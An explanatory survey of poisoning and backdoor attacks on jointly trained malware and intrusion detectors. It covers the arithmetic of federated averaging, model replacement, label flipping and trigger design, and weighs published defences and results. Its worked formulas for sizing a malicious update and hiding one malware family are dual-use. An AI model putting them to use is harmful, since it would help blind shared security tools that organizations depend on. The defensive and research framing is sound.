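# Poisoning and Byzantine participants in federated and shared security models

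## What is a jointly trained or shared detector, and who can corrupt it?

A malware detector decides whether a file is malicious, and an intrusion detector decides whether activity on a network or a machine is part of an attack. Older detectors check files and activity against signatures, which are patterns that analysts have written down for known attacks. Many newer ones use machine learning, in which a training program adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Organizations often pool their knowledge to train a detector, since each encounters only a small share of the attacks in circulation. But a detector that learns from many contributors can also learn something false from one of them, which security researchers call poisoning when it is deliberate.

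*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. The target was a security program that wrote signatures for computer worms. Researchers fed it suspicious-looking traffic containing made-up patterns, which caused it to misidentify what real worms have in common.

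### What a detector learns from

A supervised detector learns from labeled examples, such as files marked malicious or benign, or network connections marked attack or normal. An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like, without needing examples of attacks, and raises an alarm when activity fits that pattern poorly.

*DÏoT* (Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues, 2018) presents an anomaly detector for cameras, smart plugs and other connected devices in a home. The detector runs on the gateway, which links the home to the internet. It turns each packet into a symbol based on seven properties, such as direction, length and the time since the previous packet. A neural network then estimates the probability of each symbol from the twenty before it. The gateway raises an alarm if more than half of the packets in a window of 250 have an estimated probability below 1%. In tests on devices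 that the researchers had infected with the Mirai malware, the detector flagged 95.6% of the attack windows. It raised no false alarms during a week of ordinary use of 14 devices.

To poison a supervised detector, an attacker usually wants to influence the labels. An anomaly detector treats whatever is in its training traffic as normal, so an attacker may only need to get some attack traffic into that data early.

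The most obvious reason to train a detector jointly is a shortage of data. Nguyen and colleagues' model for one make of smart plug needed a little under 25 hours of traffic before its false alarms disappeared. Ten homes that train together need about 2.5 hours each. Supervised detectors also need examples that someone has labelled, and Busnel and Lavaur remark in *Federated Learning and Network Security*, a tutorial on shared intrusion detection, that organizations rarely have the large labelled datasets that deep learning needs. Another reason is that an intruder who moves from one company's machines to another's leaves part of the trail in each company's logs. In *ENTENTE*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) work with detectors that represent a network's logs as a graph, with machines as nodes and communications as edges, and look for edges that should not be there.

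### Three ways to pool

The first arrangement is federated learning. Each participant trains a model on its own data and sends only the model, or the changes in it, to a coordinator, which combines what it receives into one global model. Keeping the raw data local is important for security logs because they show who communicates with whom, and Xu and colleagues point to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act as obstacles to collecting them in one place. Federated training can reduce accuracy only slightly. When Nguyen and colleagues split their training data among 15 clients, the detection rate was 94.07%, compared with 95.60% for a model they trained centrally.

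Other organizations don't train models together but learn from the same data. Antivirus companies and researchers take files from the same sharing platforms and often use multi-scanner labels, which mark a file as malicious or benign based on the verdicts of many antivirus engines. Another shared source is the threat feed, a continually updated list of internet addresses, domain names, file fingerprints and other indicators that contributors have reported as hostile. Subscribers load these feeds into their own detectors and firewalls. An error in shared data can reach everyone who uses it, including organizations that don't know of each other.

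In the third arrangement, a collaborative intrusion detection network, the detectors stay separate but consult one another. (Busnel and Lavaur use a similar name, collaborative intrusion detection system, more broadly to include federated detectors.) A detector that cannot confidently judge an alert sends a description of it to its peers and weights each peer's assessment by its trust in that peer. The corrupt input here is a false assessment, which does harm only to the extent that the receiving detector trusts the sender.

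### One round of federated averaging

Federated learning needs the most explanation, because what a contributor sends is a long list of numbers that nobody can read. A participant is a client in the formulas, and a site when it is an organization. What it sends in one round is its update. Training runs in rounds, often hundreds of them, and one round goes as follows:

1. The coordinator selects the clients that will take part and sends them the current global model.
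2. Each client continues the training of that model on its own data, usually for several passes.
3. Client *i* sends back its new parameters, *W_i*, and the number of examples it trained on, *n_i*.
4. The coordinator applies an aggregation rule, a function that turns all the updates into one new global model, *G*.
5. The clients receive *G*, use it for detection, and start from it in the next round.

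The standard aggregation rule is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced together with the term federated learning:

G = Σ (n_i / n) · W_i, where n = Σ n_i

Each parameter of the global model is thus an average of the clients' values, with more weight given to clients with more data. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition models with different random starting points produced a model that performed badly, while averaging two with the same starting point produced a model better than either. This is why each round begins from a common model. They also listed clients that send corrupted updates among the practical issues outside the scope of their paper.

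The formula puts no limit on *W_i*. Suppose ten sites have equal weight. Nine honest sites send 0.2 for some parameter, and the tenth sends 5. The mean is 0.68, more than three times the honest value.

A client can also falsify its weight, because the coordinator never sees the data and normally uses whatever *n_i* the client declares. If each of the ten sites holds 1,000 examples and one of them claims 9,000, that site's weight rises from 10% to 50%, and the mean in the example becomes 2.6. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) calls this a weight attack and describes two versions, in which either a client with very little data claims an ordinary amount or a client with an ordinary amount claims far more. A coordinator could reject implausible claims, but honest organizations differ so much in size that a ninefold difference is weak evidence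 of lying. It could also weight all sites equally, which removes the incentive to lie about size but lets a very small site count as much as a very large one.

### Terms for the attacks

A Byzantine participant may send anything, whether through malice, compromise or fault. The term comes from distributed computing, where Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease in 1982 compared unreliable computers to Byzantine generals, some of them traitors who tell different colleagues different things. The definition ignores motive because a site with a broken preprocessing script can do the same damage as a saboteur, and an aggregation rule that tolerates one should tolerate the other. Such robust rules replace the plain mean with an estimate that a few extreme updates cannot shift far.

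NIST separates poisoning attacks by what the attacker corrupts. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples. In the simplest case, label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels, for instance by marking attack traffic as benign. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's parameters directly. In a federation, the attacker does this by sending a manipulated update, regardless of what the local data would have produced. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses*, consider model poisoning the more serious threat because poisoned data can act only by changing the parameters. A client that can send any update can send the one that poisoned data would have produced, as well as many others.

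Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack tries to lower the detector's overall accuracy. NIST classes it as an attack on availability, since a detector that nobody can rely on is as good as absent. A backdoor makes the detector err on inputs the attacker chose and behave normally on the rest. In the NIST taxonomy, a backdoor needs a trigger, which is a pattern the attacker adds to training examples and later to the inputs that are meant to slip through. NIST calls errors on a few particular samples without a trigger targeted poisoning. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey by researchers from 25 institutions, uses "targeted attack" and "backdoor" as synonyms and includes "semantic" backdoors that require no change to the input, such as a model that classifies all green cars as birds. The wider sense suits detectors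 better, because a malware author may simply want one family of programs to pass unmodified.

Avent and colleagues add that targeted and untargeted aims can overlap. An attack on a feature present in every test example is untargeted in effect, whatever the attacker intended.

Measuring a backdoor takes two numbers. The attack success rate, which some papers call backdoor accuracy, is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that the poisoned model gets wrong as intended. Main-task accuracy is the poisoned model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose a test set has 10,000 files, 20 of which belong to the attacker's malware family, and a clean detector classifies 9,900 files correctly, including those 20. If a backdoor makes the detector pass all 20 and changes nothing else, accuracy falls from 99.0% to 98.8% while the attack success rate is 100%. An operator who watches only accuracy would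 probably attribute the drop to chance. The attack success rate also needs a baseline, the clean detector's miss rate on the same family, because a clean detector may miss some of those files anyway.

Ordinary performance figures are more informative for untargeted attacks, and NIST considers such attacks usually detectable by monitoring them. But accuracy is a crude measure when attacks are rare and nearly everything is benign, and small changes in the false-alarm rate can matter more. Nguyen and colleagues calculated that a false-alarm rate of 0.67% would have meant about eight alarms a day in their small test deployment, and hundreds a day in a home with dozens of devices. An attacker who wants operators to stop reading alerts, which Busnel and Lavaur call alert fatigue, may therefore not need to change overall accuracy by even one percentage point.

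### Where the attacker sits

What an attacker can do depends mostly on position. Four positions recur in work on shared detectors.

| Position | Controls | Sees |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised device behind an honest site | The traffic or files of that device, and so a part of the site's training data | The device's own activity, and whether the site blocks it |
| Compromised site | The site's data, labels, training, update and declared n_i, until someone there notices | The site's data, and the global model in each round |
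| Dishonest member | The same, with no honest staff to notice | The same, and whatever the members tell one another |
| Outsider who submits files or sends traffic | The content of those files or that traffic, seldom the labels | Public verdicts, or whether an attack gets through |

An attacker in any position can carry out some data poisoning, but model poisoning requires a compromised site or a dishonest member. The same positions exist in threat feeds, where a false indicator replaces the manipulated update, and in consultation networks, where a false answer does.

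Designers of detectors often rule out some of these positions. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the gateway is not compromised, and that devices stay clean from the factory until the gateway has learned their normal behaviour. The first assumption excludes model poisoning altogether. The second is weaker, and a later attack on this type of smart-home gateway entered through compromised devices. The threat model of Xu and colleagues is broader. An attacker may order compromised machines to make innocent-looking connections during training, so that later malicious ones blend in, or may manipulate the site's update itself. They still assume that the network equipment logs all this traffic correctly.

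An outsider's position takes almost no effort to reach, although it looks weak. Vassilev and colleagues give malware classification as a realistic case of what they call clean-label poisoning. Attackers can submit files to threat-intelligence platforms, and antivirus signatures or another external method then labels them. The attacker has to craft files that mislead a detector without setting their labels directly.

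Attackers also differ in how much they know. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit queries, and gray-box in between. A malicious federation member is a gray-box attacker that knows a lot by design, since the coordinator sends it the complete global model every round and only the other members' data remain hidden. Researchers often test defences against attackers that know even more. *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) assumes clients that collude and may even know the honest clients' updates. This assumption is pessimistic for most real federations but reasonable for testing a defence. Attacks could also come from the coordinator or the communication channel, but Liang and colleagues regard the client side as the most common place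 for a poisoning attacker.

### Ten organizations or ten million devices

Federations are either cross-device or cross-silo, and most research on federated learning has focused on the larger, cross-device kind. In cross-device federations, the clients are phones or household devices. Avent and colleagues put typical populations at a million to ten billion, of which the coordinator selects 50 to 5,000 for each round, and a given device will probably take part only once. In cross-silo federations, the clients are organizations, typically 2 to 100 of them, and each can take part in every round. Most detectors that companies train together are cross-silo.

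One bad device among 5,000 makes up 0.02% of the participants in a training round and is very likely absent from the next. An attacker would have to control 100,000 devices to hold 10% of a population of one million. In a federation of ten organizations, one bad member makes up 10% of the participants in every round, even if it reports *n_i* truthfully. Taking part in every round also helps the attacker because, according to Vassilev and colleagues, most backdoors fade from a federated model unless the compromised clients keep participating. They also note that untargeted model poisoning usually requires a large percentage of the clients, and three organizations would make up 30% of a federation of ten.

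The members of a small federation are identified and probably under contract, so the coordinator can question or expel one, whereas in a typical cross-device system it cannot even address a particular device. But it is hard to know which member to suspect. Organizations run different equipment and face different attacks, so even honest members have different data (called heterogeneous, or non-IID, data) and send different updates. With only ten updates to compare, an unusual one may come from an attacker, or from an honest hospital when the other nine members are banks.

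## How can a contributor teach a shared detector to ignore one malware family?

A contributor who wants the detector to miss one malware family has to change its output on a small group of inputs without changing its output on the rest. Training makes this easier because it only reduces the average error, and one small family has little effect on that average.

### How a narrow error fits into an accurate model

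Liu, Man and colleagues (2024), in *Act in Collusion*, write out what a malicious client in a federation tries to minimize. A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's outputs are, and the malicious client adds two of them together:

loss on clean examples with their true labels + loss on poisoned examples with the label the attacker wants

The two parts of the sum conflict only where poisoned examples resemble clean examples with different labels. Elsewhere, a large model can usually fit both, so the client can find parameters that make the whole sum small.

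*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the attack geometrically. Each file is a point whose coordinates are its measured features, such as its size, and the classifier draws a boundary between the malicious and benign regions. Poisoned examples form a dense patch on one side, and training bends the boundary around the patch. The attacker needs few poisoned examples if there are few honest ones nearby or if the classifier already had low confidence in that region.

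A malware family can be a convenient target for a malicious contributor. Its members share code, so they tend to lie close together in the detector's feature space, and the detector can learn to ignore them with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. A family that resembles many others should be harder to hide, because honest contributors' examples of those other families teach the detector to flag similar files.

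### Added triggers and family traits

An attacker can make the detector respond to something added to the malware or to the malware itself.

An attacker can put the same meaningless marker into many harmless programs and contribute them, correctly labeled as benign, to the training data. The model learns to treat the marker as evidence that a file is harmless. The attacker later adds the marker to malware, where it outweighs the signs of malice. This doesn't help copies of the malware already in circulation evade detection, because they lack the marker.

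When the trigger is the family's own traits, the attacker doesn't need to modify the malware, and existing copies also evade detection. But the model must then learn from examples of the family that are labeled benign or, for an anomaly detector, treated as normal activity. A dishonest member of a federation can arrange this by label flipping, but an outsider who uploads files usually can't without manipulating the antivirus engines that supply the labels.

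A defender who tests the detector before deploying it is more likely to notice that it ignores a whole family than that it ignores samples with an added trigger. *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) points out that a few samples from each known family are enough to reveal that the detector misses one of them. The paper reports that this check detected up to 99.23% of family-wide poisoning attacks, but its abstract gives the same figure as the detector's ordinary detection rate, so the number deserves some caution. The check does much worse against an added trigger, because the defender's samples don't contain the trigger and the detector still catches them.

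### Replacing the global model in one round

According to Liu and colleagues, *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 2018) presented the first backdoor attack on federated learning. Its method, model replacement, exploits the arithmetic of federated averaging.

Take *n* sites with equal weight. The attacker trains a model at home that has good accuracy and also contains the backdoor, and wants this model, *X*, to become the new global model. The new global model is the mean of all the updates, so the attacker sets that mean equal to *X* and solves for its own update:

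W_attacker = n · X − (sum of the honest updates)

If nine of ten sites send 0.1 for a parameter, an attacker at the tenth who wants a mean of −0.5 must send 10 × (−0.5) − 9 × 0.1 = −5.9. The coordinator then computes (0.9 − 5.9) / 10 = −0.5.

The attacker normally cannot see the other sites' updates for the current round. But it has the current global model, *G*, and late in training the honest sites hardly change that model any more. Putting *G* in place of each honest update gives

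W_attacker ≈ G + n · (X − G)

so the attacker takes the change it wants and multiplies it by the number of sites. If *G* is 0.1, the result is again −5.9. A small error in the guess does little harm to the attack: if the honest sites turn out to send 0.12, the mean is −0.482. Early in training the honest sites still move a long way in each round, so the guess is worse and later rounds are more likely to undo the result.

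Model replacement is crude because the attacker has to outweigh all the other participants at once. In the example, the attacker's parameter moves by −6.0 while the honest sites barely move theirs. The same holds across the whole model, so the attacker's update is ten times as long as the change it wants, and with a hundred equal clients it would be a hundred times as long. A coordinator would notice this just by measuring the length of each update.

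An attacker can make the jump smaller. Two colluding sites out of ten could each send −2.9. A site that inflates its declared number of examples until it holds half the total weight needs to send only −1.1. An attacker can also spread the change over many rounds, which suits a small federation where every member takes part in each round. These methods are less conspicuous, but they still require control of a site's update.

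### Mirai traffic in honest homes

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had attacked image classification and word prediction. The founding experiment on a jointly trained intrusion detector was *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (2020), in which Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues attacked DÏoT, a smart-home anomaly detector that several of them had helped design. Their attacker controls some of the cameras, plugs and other devices behind the gateways, and can buy and connect more, but never tampers with a gateway itself.

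An infected device mixes a little Mirai traffic into its ordinary traffic. The gateway records both as training data, because there is too little Mirai traffic in any window to raise an alarm. The gateway follows the training protocol correctly, but it sends an update that treats some Mirai traffic as normal. The coordinator averages this update with the others and returns a global model that is slightly less likely to flag Mirai traffic. After a few rounds, the model accepts Mirai traffic even when no ordinary traffic is mixed in. The attacker doesn't need to design a trigger, because the model has learned to accept the malware's own packet sequences.

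The researchers used recordings of normal traffic from 46 devices, 18 in a smart home and 28 in an office. The attack traffic came from five devices they had infected with Mirai and covered 13 types of activity, including scanning for new victims and flooding a target with requests. To simulate the federation, they divided the recordings for each type of device among clients, giving each client about 3,000 packets.

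Nguyen and colleagues measured how much Mirai traffic a device could send past the gateway undetected. They added malicious data to each of 7,688 windows of normal traffic until the detector raised an alarm. The alarm came at an average of 36.7% malicious data, with a spread of 6.5 percentage points. DÏoT's rule allows this much because it requires more than half of the packets in a window to look improbable.

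They then ran the attack with 100 clients on traffic from one make of weather station. Infected devices sat behind 20% of the gateways, and the poisoned data rate was 35%, or 35 malicious packets for every 100 normal ones at those gateways. If all the gateways record equal amounts of normal traffic, Mirai makes up about 6.5% of the federation's training data. The global model accepted all the Mirai traffic in the test, a backdoor accuracy of 100%. It fell below 100% only when 5% or fewer of the gateways had infected devices.

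The researchers also tried two defences, both with 25 of the 100 models poisoned.

The first defence, clustering, sorts the models into two groups by the distances between them and discards the smaller group. It filtered out the poisoned models at a poisoned data rate of 30% but not at 20%, where backdoor accuracy reached 100% after three rounds. At that lower rate, the poisoned models were about as close to some honest models as the honest models were to one another. Clustering would therefore probably have filtered out the poisoned models in the main result, which used a rate of 35%, but the attacker could use a lower rate and wait a few rounds.

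The second defence shrinks any update that exceeds a length limit (clipping) and adds random noise to the average. Nguyen and colleagues set the limit from the lengths of honest updates. This would have weakened model replacement, but a gateway that trains normally on lightly poisoned data sends an update of ordinary length. Backdoor accuracy still reached 100% after four rounds at a poisoned data rate of 20% or more. The strongest noise they tried did not stop the attack, and it cut main-task accuracy from 100% to 94.2%. That loss is serious for a home detector because 5.8% of normal traffic would raise alarms. By the DÏoT designers' arithmetic, that would mean about seventy false alarms a day in their small test deployment.

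The attack works so well partly because honest gateways in clean homes train only on normal traffic. They have no Mirai examples that would correct the global model, so their updates only dilute the poisoned ones.

Main-task accuracy in this experiment is the share of normal traffic that the model accepts, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 100% on both main-task and backdoor accuracy. The results show that Mirai passed without extra false alarms, but not that the detector could still recognize other attacks. Scanning and flooding are common among botnets, so the detector may well have stopped recognizing other families too.

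The simulated clients were also more alike than those in a real federation. All the clients in a test held traffic from the same type of device, recorded in the same few places. Real homes differ more, which would make the honest models differ more from one another and probably make a poisoned one harder to detect.

### Malware classifiers trained on pooled files

The experiments with malware files used central training, in which one organization trains one model on a pool of files, as an antivirus company does with samples from a sharing platform. The attackers contribute correctly labeled benign files and rely on an added trigger.

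Severi and colleagues trained on 600,000 Windows files, half of them malicious. They chose the trigger by estimating how much each feature contributes to a classifier's decisions. When 1% of the training files (6,000) were poisoned, a classifier based on decision trees recognized fewer than 3% of the malicious files that carried the trigger, all of which it would have caught before. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

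That attacker could set any feature to any value found in benign files. A real attacker has to produce programs that still run, and the researchers could freely adjust only 17 of the 2,351 features in arbitrary Windows programs. With this restriction, the attacker needed about 2% poison for a similar effect. If the attacker also had no access to the target model and knew only a fifth of the training data, detection of triggered malware fell by about 11% at 1% poison and 40% at 4%. This is still a serious loss for a security product, but much smaller than the headline figure.

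Severi and colleagues' backdoor lets through any malware that carries its trigger, whoever wrote it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Jigsaw Puzzle* that this breadth is a weakness, because malware authors have little reason to protect anyone else's work and a backdoor that covers all malware leaves a large trace in the model. A detection method that compares a suspect model with thousands of clean and backdoored models built for the purpose could recognize this backdoor with an AUC of 0.919 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

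Jigsaw Puzzle limits the backdoor to one family. The attacker searches for a trigger *m* that minimizes

λ₁ · loss(own family + m, benign) + λ₂ · loss(other malware + m, malicious) + λ₃ · loss(benign files + m, benign) + λ₄ · size(m)

where each λ sets how much a term counts. The result is a trigger that is weak evidence of harmlessness by itself but tips the decision in combination with traits that the author's programs share. Neither piece is enough alone, hence the name. An old sample of the family without the trigger is still detected, so a per-family test with ordinary samples would come out clean.

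The researchers tested this on about 150,000 Android apps, including malware from 400 families. They poisoned 0.1% of the training set, roughly a hundred apps, and tried ten families. Five of them give an idea of the range:

| Protected family | Own samples that passed with the trigger | Other malware that passed with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 97.9% | 23.4% |
| Leadbolt | 92.7% | 8.7% |
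| Tencentprotect | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| Cussul | 91.6% | 66.3% |
| Airpush | 74.2% | 12.3% |

These percentages cover only samples that the clean model had classified correctly, so they measure the effect of the backdoor. Performance on ordinary files stayed almost the same for all ten families. The selectivity is imperfect, and for Cussul two thirds of other malware would also have passed if it carried the trigger. But other attackers' malware won't contain the trigger unless they copy it, so the imperfect selectivity mostly affects how easily a defender can find the backdoor.

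These results assume an attacker with the full training data and a local model of the same design. When the attacker had only a tenth of the data, the attack success rate was still 95.0% for Mobisec but fell to 49.4% for Tencentprotect. Yang and colleagues also built triggers from real code from benign apps, and report that the attack remained effective but was slightly easier to detect.

Shapira and colleagues target something even smaller, a single piece of malware. Their attacker chooses benign files that resemble it and adds the trigger to them. For the malware to escape detection every time, the poisoned files had to make up 7.5% of the training set on average, and a little under 4% in the best case. They estimate that a fully successful attack on a real public source would take a few million files. They suggest an attacker might manage this with a large botnet, or by hiding the trigger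 in a popular code library so that other people's software carries it. Both methods seem possible for a state but excessive for most criminals.

Recent work tries to make small amounts of poison more effective. When poisoned files are correctly labelled as benign, the detector can already classify them from their other features, so training does little to teach it the trigger. *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore alters benign programs to look malicious to the detector before adding the trigger, which makes the trigger the easiest feature to link to the benign label. The paper further trains an existing detector on new files and reports success rates above 90% with 1% poison. Averaged over five repetitions, the rates were lower, at 65% to 73% on one detector, depending on the variant, and about 14% on another. Without the alteration, the averages were about 5% and 10% respectively,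 so altering the programs helped substantially on the first detector but only slightly on the second.

A second model can also make the attack harder. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) add a drift detector, which picks out files that look unlike the training data and sends the 500 strangest to a human analyst. Against the malware classifier alone, their strongest triggers succeeded in 87% to 100% of cases. In the combined system, more poison sometimes made the attack less successful. Some drift detectors compress each file into a short description and learn to reconstruct the file from it. Many similar poisoned files crowd the space these descriptions use for normal software, so the model moves files with the trigger further out, where they look strange and reach the analyst.

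### Triggers in network traffic

Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *PCAP-Backdoor*, applied a similar attack to network traffic, again with central training. An intrusion detector usually works from statistics, such as the average size and timing of a device's packets, rather than from the raw packets. An attacker who controls one device can add bursts of harmless packets that shift those statistics in a characteristic way. The detector learns to classify the shifted pattern as benign, and the attacker later adds the same bursts to attack traffic.

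In tests on traffic from an industrial control system, 78% to 98% of the triggered attacks got past the detector when poisoned traffic made up 2% of the training set. Label flipping required changing 35% to 60% of the labels to get all attacks of the same types through. The gap is large, although the comparison somewhat favors the trigger because the researchers required a 100% success rate for label flipping and a lower one for the trigger.

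The trigger worked only 39% of the time for Mirai, which Chathoth and Lee attribute to a small dataset in which each device contributed few packets. The difference from the smart-home experiment also makes sense because the detector here could learn from labelled Mirai examples from a trusted source, and the attacker contributed only benign traffic.

Results from central training apply only loosely to a federation. If ten sites have equal amounts of data, 1% of the combined pool is 10% of one site's data, which a dishonest member could easily poison. That member could also choose its own labels and do without a trigger. But the coordinator averages models rather than data, so the malicious site's influence depends on its weight in the average and on what the other nine have learned about the same family. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment is the only one of these that used federated training,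 and its detector was an anomaly detector, to which the other sites contribute no information about the malware.

### After the attacker leaves

Backdoors usually fade after the attacker leaves a federation, because the honest sites keep training the poisoned model. If the attacker moved a parameter from 0.1 to −0.5 and honest training closes a tenth of the remaining gap each round, less than half of the gap is left after seven rounds and about 4% after thirty. If nothing in the honest data affects that parameter, it stays at −0.5.

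How quickly a backdoor fades should therefore depend on the remaining sites' data. If other sites encounter the malware family and label it correctly, their updates directly counteract a backdoor based on the family's own traits. If the family is rare, there may be no such updates. An added trigger almost never occurs in honest data, so a backdoor that relies on one fades only as a side effect of other learning. None of the experiments above measured how quickly a backdoor fades from a federated detector. Nguyen and colleagues' figures of three and four rounds are for planting the backdoor.

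Model replacement works best late in training, when honest sites barely change the model. Few rounds then remain to undo the backdoor, and if training stops soon afterwards, every site deploys it intact.

Backdoors can also weaken one another. Liu and colleagues simulated a federated traffic-sign classifier in which three malicious clients planted backdoors with different triggers. When the model learned a new backdoor, an earlier one often weakened sharply because the updates pushed the model in different directions. In their wider tests, the success rates of some backdoors planted with existing methods fell below 50%, and a few fell close to zero. Their own method, which makes the malicious updates more alike, kept every backdoor above 80%. Two unrelated attackers would not coordinate their updates this way, so they might well weaken each other's backdoors.

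In central training, the attacker doesn't have to keep participating, because the poisoned files stay in the collection. A company that retrains from scratch on the full collection plants the backdoor again each time. A company that only updates its model with new files may gradually wear the backdoor away, much as honest sites do in a federation. A backdoor from a single batch of uploads to a public archive could therefore last longer than one planted over months of membership in a federation, at least until someone finds and removes the files.

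## How much harm does deliberate mislabelling do to a federated intrusion detector?

Label flipping takes much less skill than most of the backdoors described so far, because the attacker only swaps labels and lets the site train as usual. Its measured effects vary widely between studies. In *Federated Learning Under Attack* (Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues, 2025), one site out of ten mislabelled 1% of its data, and the shared detector's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 4.3%. In *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026), the shared detector's performance did not drop even when one site out of three mislabelled 60% of its data.

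In an untargeted attack, an attacker flips labels across all classes, so that attack traffic counts as benign and benign traffic as an attack. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who instead relabels examples of one class, the source, as another class, the target. For an intrusion detector, the source might be port scans, which probe a machine for open services, and the target would be benign traffic.

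### When honest sites correct the flipped labels

The harm depends mostly on how many correct labels the other sites have for the same kind of traffic. Suppose ten sites have 100 port scans each and one site labels all of its scans benign, so 100 of the 1,000 scans have the wrong label. A model fitted to this data would give a port scan a 90% probability of being an attack and still raise an alarm. But if only two sites see port scans and one of them is the attacker, half of the labels are wrong and the model has no basis for deciding.

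Federated averaging combines models rather than data, but in a simplified case it ends up in much the same place. Let *G* be a single parameter that is positive if the detector treats port scans as attacks and negative if it treats them as benign. Site *i*'s own labels favor the value *t_i*, and in one round of local training the site covers a fraction *r_i* of the distance from *G* to *t_i*. With *n* equally weighted sites,

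next G = G + (η / n) · Σ r_i · (t_i − G)

where η is the server learning rate, the fraction of the average change that the coordinator applies (1 in ordinary federated averaging). A site without port scans has *r_i* = 0, because nothing in its data affects this parameter. *G* stops moving when the sum is zero, which happens at

G = Σ r_i · t_i / Σ r_i

Suppose correct labels pull *G* toward +2, flipped labels pull it toward −2, and each site with port scans moves its local copy halfway to its target every round. If all ten sites have port scans, *G* settles at 1.6 and the detector still catches them. If only the attacker and one honest site have them, *G* shrinks toward zero by 10% each round, falling from 2 to about 0.24 in twenty rounds. The other eight sites slow this decline but don't change its endpoint, since *n* and η both drop out of the second formula. In a real neural network the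 classes share parameters, so those eight sites would have some influence, but they would still have no port scans to correct the error.

This makes flipping labels across all classes a fairly weak attack in most federations, because every honest site has plenty of normal traffic and some common attacks. Flipping one rare class is more dangerous. The attacker also gains if it has more examples of that class than the honest sites do, since its local training then takes more steps in the wrong direction. If the attacker covers three quarters of the distance per round and the one honest site covers a quarter, *G* settles at −1 and the detector ignores port scans.

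The harm also depends on timing. The damage fades after the attacker leaves, as a backdoor does, but with eight bystanders in the average, the one honest site with port scans closes only about 5.6% of the remaining gap per round. Busnel and Lavaur also describe attackers who raise the share of poisoned data over many rounds to move the model slowly away from its optimum.

*BackFed* (2025), a benchmark that retested published backdoor attacks under common conditions, recommends a low server learning rate and a large pool of clients from which the coordinator selects only a few per round. By the arithmetic above, these settings should also help against label flipping if the attacker takes part only occasionally, because each malicious round moves the model less. They should help much less against a member of a ten-organization federation, who takes part in every round, because a lower rate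 would only delay the damage.

### Severe in some settings, slight in others

Léo Lavaur, Yann Busnel and Fabien Autrel found in *Systematic Analysis of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning* (2024) that label flipping can significantly reduce a federated intrusion detector's performance, especially when it targets particular classes. The size of the effect depended on the training parameters and the dataset. They argue that research on these detectors had overlooked the attack, and they have studied it more systematically than anyone else cited here.

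Their longer journal article, *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning* (2025), gives the range of impact as "severe to highly mitigated". Where a result falls in this range again depends on the characteristics of the dataset and on the hyperparameters, the settings designers fix before training, such as the number of local passes per round. The article also finds that mitigating the attacks is not trivial when the sites' data differ.

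Targeted flips have a stronger effect, as one would expect if correct labels from other sites provide most of the protection. The range of results also means that a single figure for the harm of label flipping has little value without the settings that produced it. To measure its own exposure, a federation would have to repeat the experiment with its own model and a realistic distribution of attacks among its members. Lavaur and colleagues published their method and tools partly for this purpose.

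Another 2025 study, *Label flipping attacks in hierarchical federated learning for intrusion detection in IoT*, examines label flipping by some participants in multi-layer federations, where intermediate coordinators combine updates from nearby devices before passing them on. The layers are meant to reduce communication and limit how far data spread. The layers alone should not dilute the effect of flipped labels, because averaging the group averages, weighted by each group's amount of data, gives every device the same weight as it would have in a single average over all devices.

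### One poisoned site in ten

Nowroozi and colleagues took about a million records from each of two public collections of network traffic, CIC and UNSW. They divided the training records among ten clients and combined the clients' models by federated averaging. One client flipped between 1% and 25% of its labels. Flipping 1% changed about 840 labels, or 0.1% of the federation's training data.

| Labels flipped at one site | Accuracy on CIC data | Accuracy on UNSW data |
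|---|---|---|
| None | 96.80% | 80.27% |
| 1% | 4.28% | 85.54% |
| 2% | 5.37% | 9.51% |
| 3% | 96.80% | 10.00% |
| 10% | 3.20% | 88.16% |
| 25% | 92.04% | 70.97% |

These results have no trend. On the CIC data, flipping 1% of the labels ruined the detector, but flipping 3% had no effect. On the UNSW data, the detector trained with 10% of labels flipped at one site was eight percentage points more accurate than the one trained on clean labels. Poisoning seems unlikely to have caused that gain.

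Another possible explanation is that the detectors gave nearly every record the same answer. They could only answer benign or malicious, and the highest and lowest accuracies on the CIC data, 96.80% and 3.20%, add up to exactly 100%. If 96.8% of the test records belonged to one class, a detector that gave every record the same answer would get one of these two scores, depending on which answer it gave. The clients in the clean federations also finished with average losses of 0.64 and 0.68, close to the 0.693 of a model that always assigns 50% to each class. So even the clean detectors had probably learned very little, and small differences in training may have determined which answer they gave to nearly every record. The researchers also drew the learning rate at random from a range whose highest value was 99 times the lowest, which would add to the differences between runs.

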